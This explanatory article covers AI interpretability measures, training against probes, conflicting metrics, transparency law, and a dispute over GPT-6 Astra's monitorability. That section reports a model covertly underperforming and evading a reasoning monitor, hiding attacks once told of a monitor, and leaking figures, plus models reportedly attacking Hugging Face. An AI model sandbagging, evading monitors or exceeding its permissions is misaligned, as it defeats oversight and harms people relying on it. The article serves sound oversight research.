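In Google's accident, for example, the penalty affected the words in the reasoning, so the researchers learned more from features of the solutions, which revealed hacks whether or not the model mentioned them. Anwar and colleagues similarly used hidden unit tests to identify hacks. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, they used a probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, to predict whether the model would answer safely. The probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71.4% to 80.2% on one benchmark, even though the reward did not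 involve a probe. They also found no meaningful change in CoT controllability after allowing for length, so the training apparently did not teach the model to control its reasoning better.

The second measure has to cover whatever training might have suppressed. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed level, but it probably would have stayed level even if a model had stopped mentioning a rare and dangerous goal. The second measure also must not influence the builder's decisions. If the builder keeps adjusting the training until the second score looks good, that score also becomes a target, though a weaker one than a term in the loss.

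The effect of training against a probe depends on whether the probe stays fixed. If it does, the network may still contain the information, and a builder can check by fitting a new probe to the finished network. If the training program refits the probe every 100 steps and keeps penalising what it detects, the network may learn to represent the information in a form that no simple probe can read. Researchers don't yet know how often either happens, or whether training against probes also makes other tools for reading activations less reliable.

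Training cannot directly optimize for a measure that has not been invented yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually high CoT controllability, which nobody knew at its release because the CoT-Control tests did not exist. A builder who saves checkpoints and reasoning texts can apply measures invented after training to them.

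## What interpretability costs, and where the measures disagree

Designing a network to be interpretable may make it worse at its task. It may also improve one interpretability measure while making another worse. Either problem can occur without the other.

### The argument that interpretability can be free

Cynthia Rudin has long argued that the conflict between interpretability and accuracy is mostly a myth. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) call it "a false dichotomy" in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the main argument. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film with four conflicting accounts of one murder. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can follow.

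Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the example of predicting who will default on a loan, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO:

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
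| One decision tree with seven endpoints | about 72% |

People can follow the additive model and the single tree. Most of the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so the additive model isn't clearly the best, but it is no less accurate than the others. The models also reach similar accuracy in different ways. Scrambling one important column of the data raised another tree-based model's loss by 18%, but logistic regression's by only 2%.

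*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops a geometric argument that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. The main assumption is that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance means how much their outputs differ. If 12 circles of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model, so there are at least 12 simple models with nearly the best accuracy.

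Noise in the data makes it easier to find a simple model that is also accurate. If chance partly determines who defaults on a loan, a complex model will learn accidents of the training data, so the builder has to simplify it anyway. Among simpler models, a larger share come close to the best. But if a complicated rule determines every answer exactly, the Rashomon set of near-best models can be tiny. Rudin and Zhong's team adds that imitating a model someone has already chosen, such as by fitting a small tree to a finished network, usually does involve a trade-off, because there is only one target to match.

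Rudin and Chen's team also concedes that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in very small models. They don't equate sparsity with interpretability, but model builders who measure interpretability by counting parts will face that loss of accuracy.

### Setting a limit

Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write the builder's problem as:

minimise the average error of f, subject to: interpretability penalty of f < C

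Here f is the model and C is the most complexity the builder will accept. Tree regularization and ExpO instead add the penalty to the loss, which can lead to a different choice:

| Model | Error | Features used | Error + 0.1 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40 | 14.0 |
| B | 11% | 12 | 12.2 |
| C | 14% | 5 | 14.5 |

Only model C meets a limit of fewer than ten features, but model B ranks first under the added penalty. A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any added penalty but can't override a limit, so a limit makes more sense when a person has to be able to work through the model.

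One example is a score for predicting seizures in intensive care. Brief rhythmic discharges on a brain recording add two points, and five other signs add one point each. A patient with these discharges and a previous seizure has three points, which means a 50% risk. The program that produces such scores allows only whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and limits how many can be non-zero. Ordinary gradient descent can't handle these restrictions, so the program searches through combinations of weights. Rudin and Carlson report that for many problems the restrictions don't reduce the best achievable performance, but they make a model that achieves it much harder to find.

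### Beyond tables of data

Other evidence on tabular data is mixed but mostly supports Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

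Such comparisons have no common scale for interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) compares interpretability only within families of models, by counting non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees. Whether a tree is more interpretable than a neural network is therefore a judgement, though an easy one when the tree has seven endpoints.

The main objection is that each column in these tables already means something to people, and that the tasks are modest. Rudin and Zhong's team mostly limits its claims to noisy data of this kind. Rudin and Chen's team claims that image networks can also be made interpretable without losing accuracy. Its evidence includes work by Koh and colleagues, whose concept bottleneck matched an ordinary network on X-rays but was slightly less accurate on birds.

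For language models, the trade-off depends on the kind of interpretability. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones. Steerling-8B's concept module may carry only a small penalty, but the data can't rule out one that grows with scale. Ordinary transformers already have low opaque serial depth. The argument from noise doesn't easily apply to language models, because it assumes a builder has to simplify to avoid overfitting, whereas larger language models have generally kept getting better at predicting new text. Many language models may have nearly the same loss, but possibly none of them is simple enough to read.

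### Searching for the trade-off

A builder can also measure the trade-off by trying many designs. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, did this for image classifiers. (NAS stands for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs.) They scored each network on accuracy and on "introspectability", which measures how differently the network represents different classes:

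introspectability = average, over all pairs of classes, of 1 − cos(angle between their average activations)

The average activations for a class are a list with one number for every neuron. Suppose a network has two neurons, and the averages are (1, 0) for cats, (1, 1) for dogs and (0, 1) for trucks. Cats and trucks are 90 degrees apart, which gives a cosine distance of 1. The other two pairs are 45 degrees apart, which gives 0.29 each. The introspectability is the average of the three distances, 0.53.

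The search chose among 15,625 possible designs for a block that repeats throughout the network. It started with random designs, trained each one, then combined and altered the better ones to produce the next generation. Introspectability is not a design-stage measure, because the program has to train a network before it can score the network's introspectability.

With two goals, there may be no single best design:

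| Network | Accuracy | Introspectability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 0.10 |
| Q | 85% | 0.30 |
| R | 83% | 0.25 |

Q beats R on both introspectability and accuracy, so there is no reason to choose R. P and Q form the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both measures. To choose between them, the builder has to decide whether a gain of 0.20 in introspectability is worth losing three percentage points of accuracy.

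These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Search | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Both goals | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Both goals, plus introspectability in the loss | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

Searching for both accuracy and introspectability did not lower the best accuracy, but the most accurate network was not the most introspectable. Median accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, though by only 0.2 points on handwritten digits and 5.8 on a harder set with 120 classes. These figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost for a modest gain in introspectability, because a search with two goals keeps some designs that are good at only one of them, including some highly introspectable networks that did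 no better than random guessing.

Carmichael and colleagues note that this trade-off seems to contradict Rudin, but they compared designs from one family, while Rudin compares different kinds of model. Any Pareto front also shows a trade-off by definition. A better test of Rudin's claim is how much accuracy a builder loses by moving a short way along the front from the most accurate design.

Introspectability has some practical value. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the images, highly introspectable networks were better at finding the errors. But the score doesn't measure whether single neurons are readable. Rotating a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did, leaves every angle between class averages unchanged, so introspectability would stay the same even though far fewer units would match a concept.

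### When one measure improves and another gets worse

Measures can also move in opposite directions when a builder changes the training. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored neurons in image classifiers using the images that activate them most. Clarity is how similar those images are to one another, polysemanticity is how far they split into different groups, and redundancy is how closely each neuron's concept matches that of another neuron. The scores for single neurons and for pairs had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

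The researchers then trained a VGG-13 network with dropout, which switches off a random share of activations at each step. Individual neurons became easier to understand, but more of them represented the same concepts, probably because duplicates protect the network when some neurons are off. Penalising large activations improved all the scores, so clarity and low redundancy don't always conflict.

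Comparing finished networks showed another conflict. ResNet-18, which is shallower and narrower than ResNet-101, had more polysemantic neurons, while ResNet-101 had more redundancy. A builder who chose ResNet-18 to limit serial computation would therefore get more polysemantic neurons. Its narrow layers are probably the cause, so a wider network of the same depth might avoid the problem.

Some measures can disagree completely because they depend on different things. A network's design determines its opaque serial depth, so two transformers with the same design have the same depth even if every neuron in one mixes many concepts. A model could also have tiny circuits for the tasks used to measure circuit size and perform poorly on every other task.

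A model can also have more than one circuit that reproduces its behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should predict "D". They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times.

The circuits found with rare and common tokens had different connections, apparently because the search picked different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, not because the models copy the two kinds of token in different ways. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that really used two different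 rules.

The fidelity score also depended on which connections the researchers kept when they tested the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A builder who sees a high fidelity score therefore needs to know how the researchers tested the circuit and whether a second search would find the same one.

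### How well do scores for the same property agree?

Scores may disagree even when they have the same name. A network's representation is disentangled if separate units stand for separate properties of the input, such as an object's size and colour. Researchers have proposed many scores for this, which reward different arrangements:

| Model | Where it stores size | Where it stores colour | One unit per property? | One property per unit? |
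|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unit 1 | Unit 1 | Yes | No |
| B | Units 1 and 2, equally | Unit 3 | No | Yes |

For each property, the mutual information gap compares the unit that carries the most information about it with the unit that carries the second most. Model A scores a perfect 1. Model B scores 0 for size and 1 for colour, an average of 0.5. DCI Disentanglement instead measures whether each unit captures only one property, so model B scores higher on it.

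*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found such a reversal in trained networks. One model scored 0.66 on the mutual information gap and 0.77 on DCI Disentanglement, while another scored 0.33 and 0.94. The two looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one unit at a time and inspected the resulting images. Most scores were at least mildly correlated across models, but they depended on how the researchers estimated the link between units and properties.

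*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) found that scores often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, so two people tuning the same kind of model with different scores would have chosen different settings. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) found that rankings changed frequently when the comparison included a model with a much larger representation. Scores that agree on one type of network may therefore disagree on a new one.

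Two scores may disagree because one of them is noisy, rather than because they capture different properties. *DocXEval* (2026) compared scores for how faithfully explanations describe models that read documents. Several scores ranked the explanation methods in much the same order. Two had no correlation with the others, and these two also didn't reliably distinguish between the methods.

Scores can also agree and still be wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used three scores to choose between pairs of circuits, then checked which circuit better matched the model's behaviour on new data. In one group of comparisons, all three scores ranked 1,354 pairs wrongly. Only one particular score misranked another 1,709 pairs, so using several scores would have caught some errors. But scores that share a flaw can make the same errors, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

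### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Researchers often test interpretability techniques on "model organisms", models they have trained to have a known quirk. A technique that finds the quirk might also find problems nobody planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result depends on how the quirk was trained into the model.

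The researchers trained 61 models, based on two small language models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of war. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that described or implied the quirk, and some from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it. In the most realistic version, the researchers mixed these pairs into the model's original post-training instead of adding a separate stage at the end.

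A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to diagnose, so the researchers adjusted the training to make each quirk appear at a similar rate across models. Among the models based on OLMo2-1B, the cake quirk appeared in 23% to 31% of relevant answers, the Italian quirk in 9% to 15%, and the submarine quirk in 75% to 81% for the models in the main comparison.

Szablewski and colleagues then applied four techniques to activations, mainly by comparing each model with the one it came from:

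- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Activation steering** exaggerates the change that training made to the activations, so that the model's text may reveal the quirk.
- **The logit lens** applies the model's readout to an earlier layer to see which words it favours.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

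The results varied widely between models with the same quirk. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. For activation oracles, the average success rates were:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Answer pairs within the original post-training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
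| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on answer pairs in a separate stage | 6.0% |

How hard the quirk was to find depended on the data as well as the method. Replacing the submarine data with newly generated examples generally made the quirk harder to find, even though the models showed it about as often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The order of the training examples mattered much less, although the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to find.

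These results make the training recipe a design variable, like the number of layers. All the models based on OLMo2-1B have the same architecture, and therefore the same opaque serial depth. Tests of how often they show the quirk would also barely distinguish between them. Yet the training objective and the source of the data affected how much the techniques revealed. A builder who compares only architectures will miss these differences, and a technique that works on models trained with one recipe may fail on models trained with another.

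The study doesn't show which recipe a builder should choose. The rankings changed between quirks, techniques and base models, although putting the answer pairs into the original post-training often made the quirk hardest to find. The quirks were also harmless and the models small. A quirk may be easy to find even if the rest of the model is no easier to understand. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training in a separate stage may leave traces of its unnatural writing style, which would help a technique detect that something had changed.

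## Writing interpretability into a design as a requirement

Interpretability measures can conflict, and training can make a network harder to read even when its architecture stays the same. A builder who asks only for a "transparent" network has therefore not ruled anything out. To turn that wish into a requirement that someone can check, the builder has to specify:

- the measure, including its settings;
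- the stage at which to take it;
- a threshold, or a reference model to compare with;
- who checks the result;
- what happens if the network fails.

"The model's reasoning should stay readable" specifies none of these. A complete version might prohibit training until an outside auditor confirms that the design's opaque serial depth is at most twice that of Gemma 3 27B, using the same program to measure both. Depth may be the wrong thing to limit, but people can at least tell whether a design meets this requirement.

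### Standards, law and industry advice

IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard for autonomous systems, grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate grades for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 requires documentation. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A hospital robot could reach level 4 for nurses but only level 1 for accident investigators.

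Separate grades make sense because, as Barez and colleagues noted, an explanation that is clear to one audience may be opaque to another. But the standard lets the developer or customer choose the target level. Its levels also mostly describe what a system must provide, so a robot could answer every "why" question without the answers reflecting what caused its behaviour.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to delay it until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Authorities can order a developer to correct or withdraw a system,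 and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article requires operation to be "sufficiently transparent" but does not specify how to measure this.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice calls for the evaluation of monitorability to be filed with the AI Office, which supervises such models. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, makes the legal case for going further, arguing that AI can't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

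AI researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed more specific rules in a 2025 position paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommends that developers publish monitorability results and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer that releases a model whose architecture doesn't produce monitorable reasoning should document that decision. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

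Korbak and colleagues set no threshold for monitorability, partly because they don't want it to override everything else. They would accept slightly less monitorability if rewarding good reasoning steps made a model much better aligned with what people want. They also warn that firmly committing to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has published a brief with the same title, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. All else equal, it recommends architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computation, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Opaque serial depth could turn this recommendation into a checkable rule. But all else isn't equal when an architecture with more hidden reasoning is cheaper or more capable, which is why a developer would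 be tempted to use it. The brief gives one example of a trade-off, in which a developer gives up a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much less legible.

| | Measure | Stage | Threshold | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Levels 0 to 5 for each audience | Design and finished system | Developer or customer chooses | Whoever assesses the system | No penalty in the standard |
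| Article 13 | None | Before sale | "Sufficiently transparent" | Developer or outside assessor, then authorities | Correction, withdrawal or fine |
| Korbak and colleagues | Monitorability tests | Training and release | None | Developer, with published results | Developer weighs it against other factors |
| Frontier Model Forum | None for architecture | Choice of architecture | Long reasoning has to pass through text | Developer | None |

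The law penalises non-compliance but lacks a scale like the one in the IEEE standard, which carries no penalty. The two proposals for language models rely on the developer's judgement.

### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

A dispute over one model in September 2026 showed what happens when these parts are missing. On September 1, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Its source was an anonymous person familiar with the model's development.

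OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked.

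*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collects the reactions, quotes another OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, denying the stronger claim that OpenAI uses "neuralese" models, which reason in a form people can't read. His colleague Joshua Achiam would neither confirm nor deny the report. Some later coverage, including Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026), treats the looping as established. But the monitorability section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's safety tests, doesn't name the technique.

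The factor of two is informative if it is right. On the scale that Sheffield and colleagues use, doubling the depth of a model that scores 4,920 gives 9,840, far below the 492,000 it would reach with 100 latent reasoning steps. But outsiders can't check the claim, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture and Pachocki didn't define "depth", which could mean the number of layers or the longest chain of operations. A comparison with an open model, using a published method, would have avoided both problems.

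### The system card's results

OpenAI published the system card on September 3. It compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in AISI's version of the test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
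| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after the model was told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The time horizon estimate may be too high, because Astra may have been trained on some of the problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which used other tasks, put it between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 15 minutes would be a large increase.

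The last row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI told both models to underperform, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor looking specifically for this behaviour could read their reasoning but missed nearly all of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly.

When nothing encouraged the models to hide, Astra's reasoning was still less informative than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length, although two tests still showed a clear difference. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, in one case because Astra was worse at hiding confidential figures it had leaked.

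In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about this monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

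Astra seems unable to disguise reasoning that it needs to write down. OpenAI asked it to solve mathematics problems secretly while working on code, using problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI infers that evasion may largely be limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees with this inference, because a model could write out reasoning for parts of a harmful plan that look innocent to the monitor.

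OpenAI released the model anyway because it considers good behaviour the main safeguard and monitoring an additional one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a model that is harder to monitor may also receive fewer flags, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the monitoring problem.

### The critics' case and Pachocki's

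Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought Astra probably still depended on written reasoning, though less than before. He worried more that developers would keep adding hidden computation until models hardly needed text. Buck Shlegeris, also at Redwood, made the same point about OpenAI, which could greatly increase the number of loops once a design has them.

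Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent for other companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the reported technique a violation of one of the industry's few red lines. The critics also had a recent example of written reasoning being useful. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators relied heavily on the models' reasoning to work out what had happened.

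Some critics softened after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called it "great news" because the increase in depth seemed minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but considered the risk of a slippery slope "super bad".

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety bars for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could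 enforce.

If this account is right, a limit on depth would not have prevented the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that general progress explains all of it. Based on the trend in capability, its author expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. OpenAI's research in March had also found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, but Astra's rose during that training. The essay adds that if OpenAI is right, the news is worse, because developers can undo a bad design choice more easily than they can give up capability.

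OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in controllability, but the system card's monitorability section doesn't compare the model with and without any architectural change. Extra depth would be more likely to affect what a model can do without written reasoning (its no-CoT capability) than how well it follows instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI's own study of the model lifecycle, published two months later, found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. How much Astra's architecture contributed is still unknown.

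OpenAI says depth at most doubled in the three years after GPT-4, while AISI measured a more than eightfold rise in time horizon between one model and the next. Astra would therefore have passed a rule whose only limit was a depth of twice GPT-4's.

OpenAI has also committed not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Until OpenAI says what the limit is, nobody can tell whether a future model has passed it.

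### Redwood Research's proposal

On September 10, Redwood Research published a proposal that would make claims like Pachocki's checkable. It asks AI companies for three things:

- **Verified reports on architecture.** Companies would regularly report the range of opaque serial depth across their models, ideally as multiples of an open model's depth. They would also disclose whether models exchange activations or store shared memories in a form people can't read.
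- **Evidence on monitorability.** Companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect it, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
- **A published policy.** Each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how it trades performance against monitorability.

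The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never releases. Covering prototypes matters because a design is easier to drop before a company has built its products around it.

Outside verifiers would not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who could also report false claims to them. During the Astra dispute, Achiam objected that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up. This approach partly answers that objection, because a ratio such as "1.8 times the open reference model" reveals much less than a description of the design.

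Alternatively or additionally, Redwood Research suggests tracking whether a new method raises no-CoT capability by more than its effect on general capability would predict. Astra might have failed this test even if its depth was acceptable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make the sort of standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. These problems affect all such schemes, but they are a stronger objection to auditing monitorability than to auditing depth, which anyone with the design can calculate.

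Redwood's proposal includes a measure, a reference model and an outside checker, but lets each company's policy set the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. No company appears to have responded to the proposal publicly. OpenAI's lifecycle study provides some of the evidence Redwood asked for, but Pachocki's factor of two still seems to be the only public figure for Astra's depth.

### What a requirement can realistically ask for

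A requirement also has to be achievable. In a December 3 update on priorities, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would favour safety work that can produce results within 18 months over a complete explanation of how networks work. Complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

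This is one company's choice, and other researchers may still make progress on complete explanation. But developers can't currently explain every circuit in a large model, so if a rule required it, they would either ignore the rule or redefine "explain". A better target is a specific question with a known answer. For example, a rule could require auditors to find a deliberately planted flaw in at least 8 of 10 test models within two days. The rule wouldn't have to specify the auditors' tools.

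The Frontier Model Forum advises preferring architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods provide similar insight. If Anthropic is right that the best tools for reading activations are not yet a primary defence, interpretability methods do not yet provide that insight.

### A hypothetical specification

The specification below is hypothetical, and its thresholds are only illustrations. It has one check for each stage of development and a final test with people.

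| Stage | Measure | Passes if | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Opaque serial depth, with as many loops as the developer will ever allow | At most 2 times a named open model's | Outside auditor | Training doesn't start |
| Pretraining, at four checkpoints | No-CoT time horizon | At most 1.5 times the trend for equally capable models | Outside evaluator | Training pauses until the developer finds the cause |
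| Post-training, for each candidate | Monitorability (g-mean²) for each property | No property falls more than 0.05 below the previous model | Separate internal team, with an outside audit | Developer returns to an earlier checkpoint or changes the training |
| Before release | How much the reasoning helps people to spot misbehaviour | Gain clearly above 0.05 | Outside research group | No release for unsupervised work |

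**Before training.** Suppose the open reference model has a depth of 4,920, so the limit is 9,840. The planned model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (2^13) and a context of 262,144 tokens (2^18). Each layer takes 4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87 steps by the formula of Sheffield and colleagues, for a total of 6,960. This is 1.4 times the reference, so the design passes. If the developer wants the option of running all the layers twice, even if only after training, the depth rises to 13,920, or 2.8 times the reference, and the design fails.

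At each pretraining checkpoint, the evaluator briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model with a standard procedure so that it can answer questions, then measures what it can do without written reasoning. If the trend for equally capable models is 6 minutes, the limit is 9. A checkpoint that reaches 12 minutes fails, even though its depth was acceptable. The developer then trains small models with and without each recent change to find out which change is responsible.

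The tasks must be unpublished, to avoid the doubt about AISI's result for Astra, and some must be too long for the model to solve. If this rule had applied to Astra, and the trend had been 9 minutes, the top of the essay's range, the limit would have been 13.5 minutes. AISI's result of 30.9 minutes is well over that, although AISI tested the finished model rather than a pretraining checkpoint.

**Post-training.** Suppose that, for one property, a monitor flagged 85% of positive cases in the previous model and left 90% of negative ones unflagged, for a score of 0.765. For the new model, the figures are 78% and 93%, and the score is 0.725, a fall just within the limit. For another property, the score falls from 0.74 to 0.57, so the model fails. If the test covers eight properties and the other six scores are unchanged, the average fall is only 0.026, which is why the rule applies to each property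 separately.

The team tests both models with the same monitor and at the reasoning length that users will get by default. Comparing only texts of equal length would miss most of the decline that OpenAI saw in Astra. In half of the runs, the team tells the model that a monitor will read its reasoning, since telling Astra this was enough to change its behaviour.

Guan and colleagues have released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite, so an outside auditor could repeat much of this check. The auditor would also need private tests in case the public ones end up in training data. A model might try to influence its own score, but OpenAI's results suggest that raising it is hard. Astra made itself less monitorable on a coding test when told to, but apparently couldn't make itself more monitorable when told to do that.

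Before release, the outside group recruits 80 software engineers and shows each 25 runs, some containing misbehaviour such as deliberate underperformance. Half see only the model's actions and outputs, and the other half also see its reasoning. If the first group classifies 62% of the runs correctly and the second group 74%, the gain is 0.12. With 1,000 judgements per group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.16, so the model passes. The true interval would be somewhat wider because judgements by the same person aren't independent.

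The actions in the runs need to be ambiguous on their own. If a model deletes a database without permission, people can see the misbehaviour without reading its reasoning, so even very clear reasoning would give a gain close to zero.

The developer doesn't see these runs until training is over, so it can't tune the model to them. If a model passes the three earlier checks but fails this one, there is a problem with the developer's measures as well as the model. The developer should replace or tighten those measures before training the next model, and the outside group should prepare new runs for the next test.
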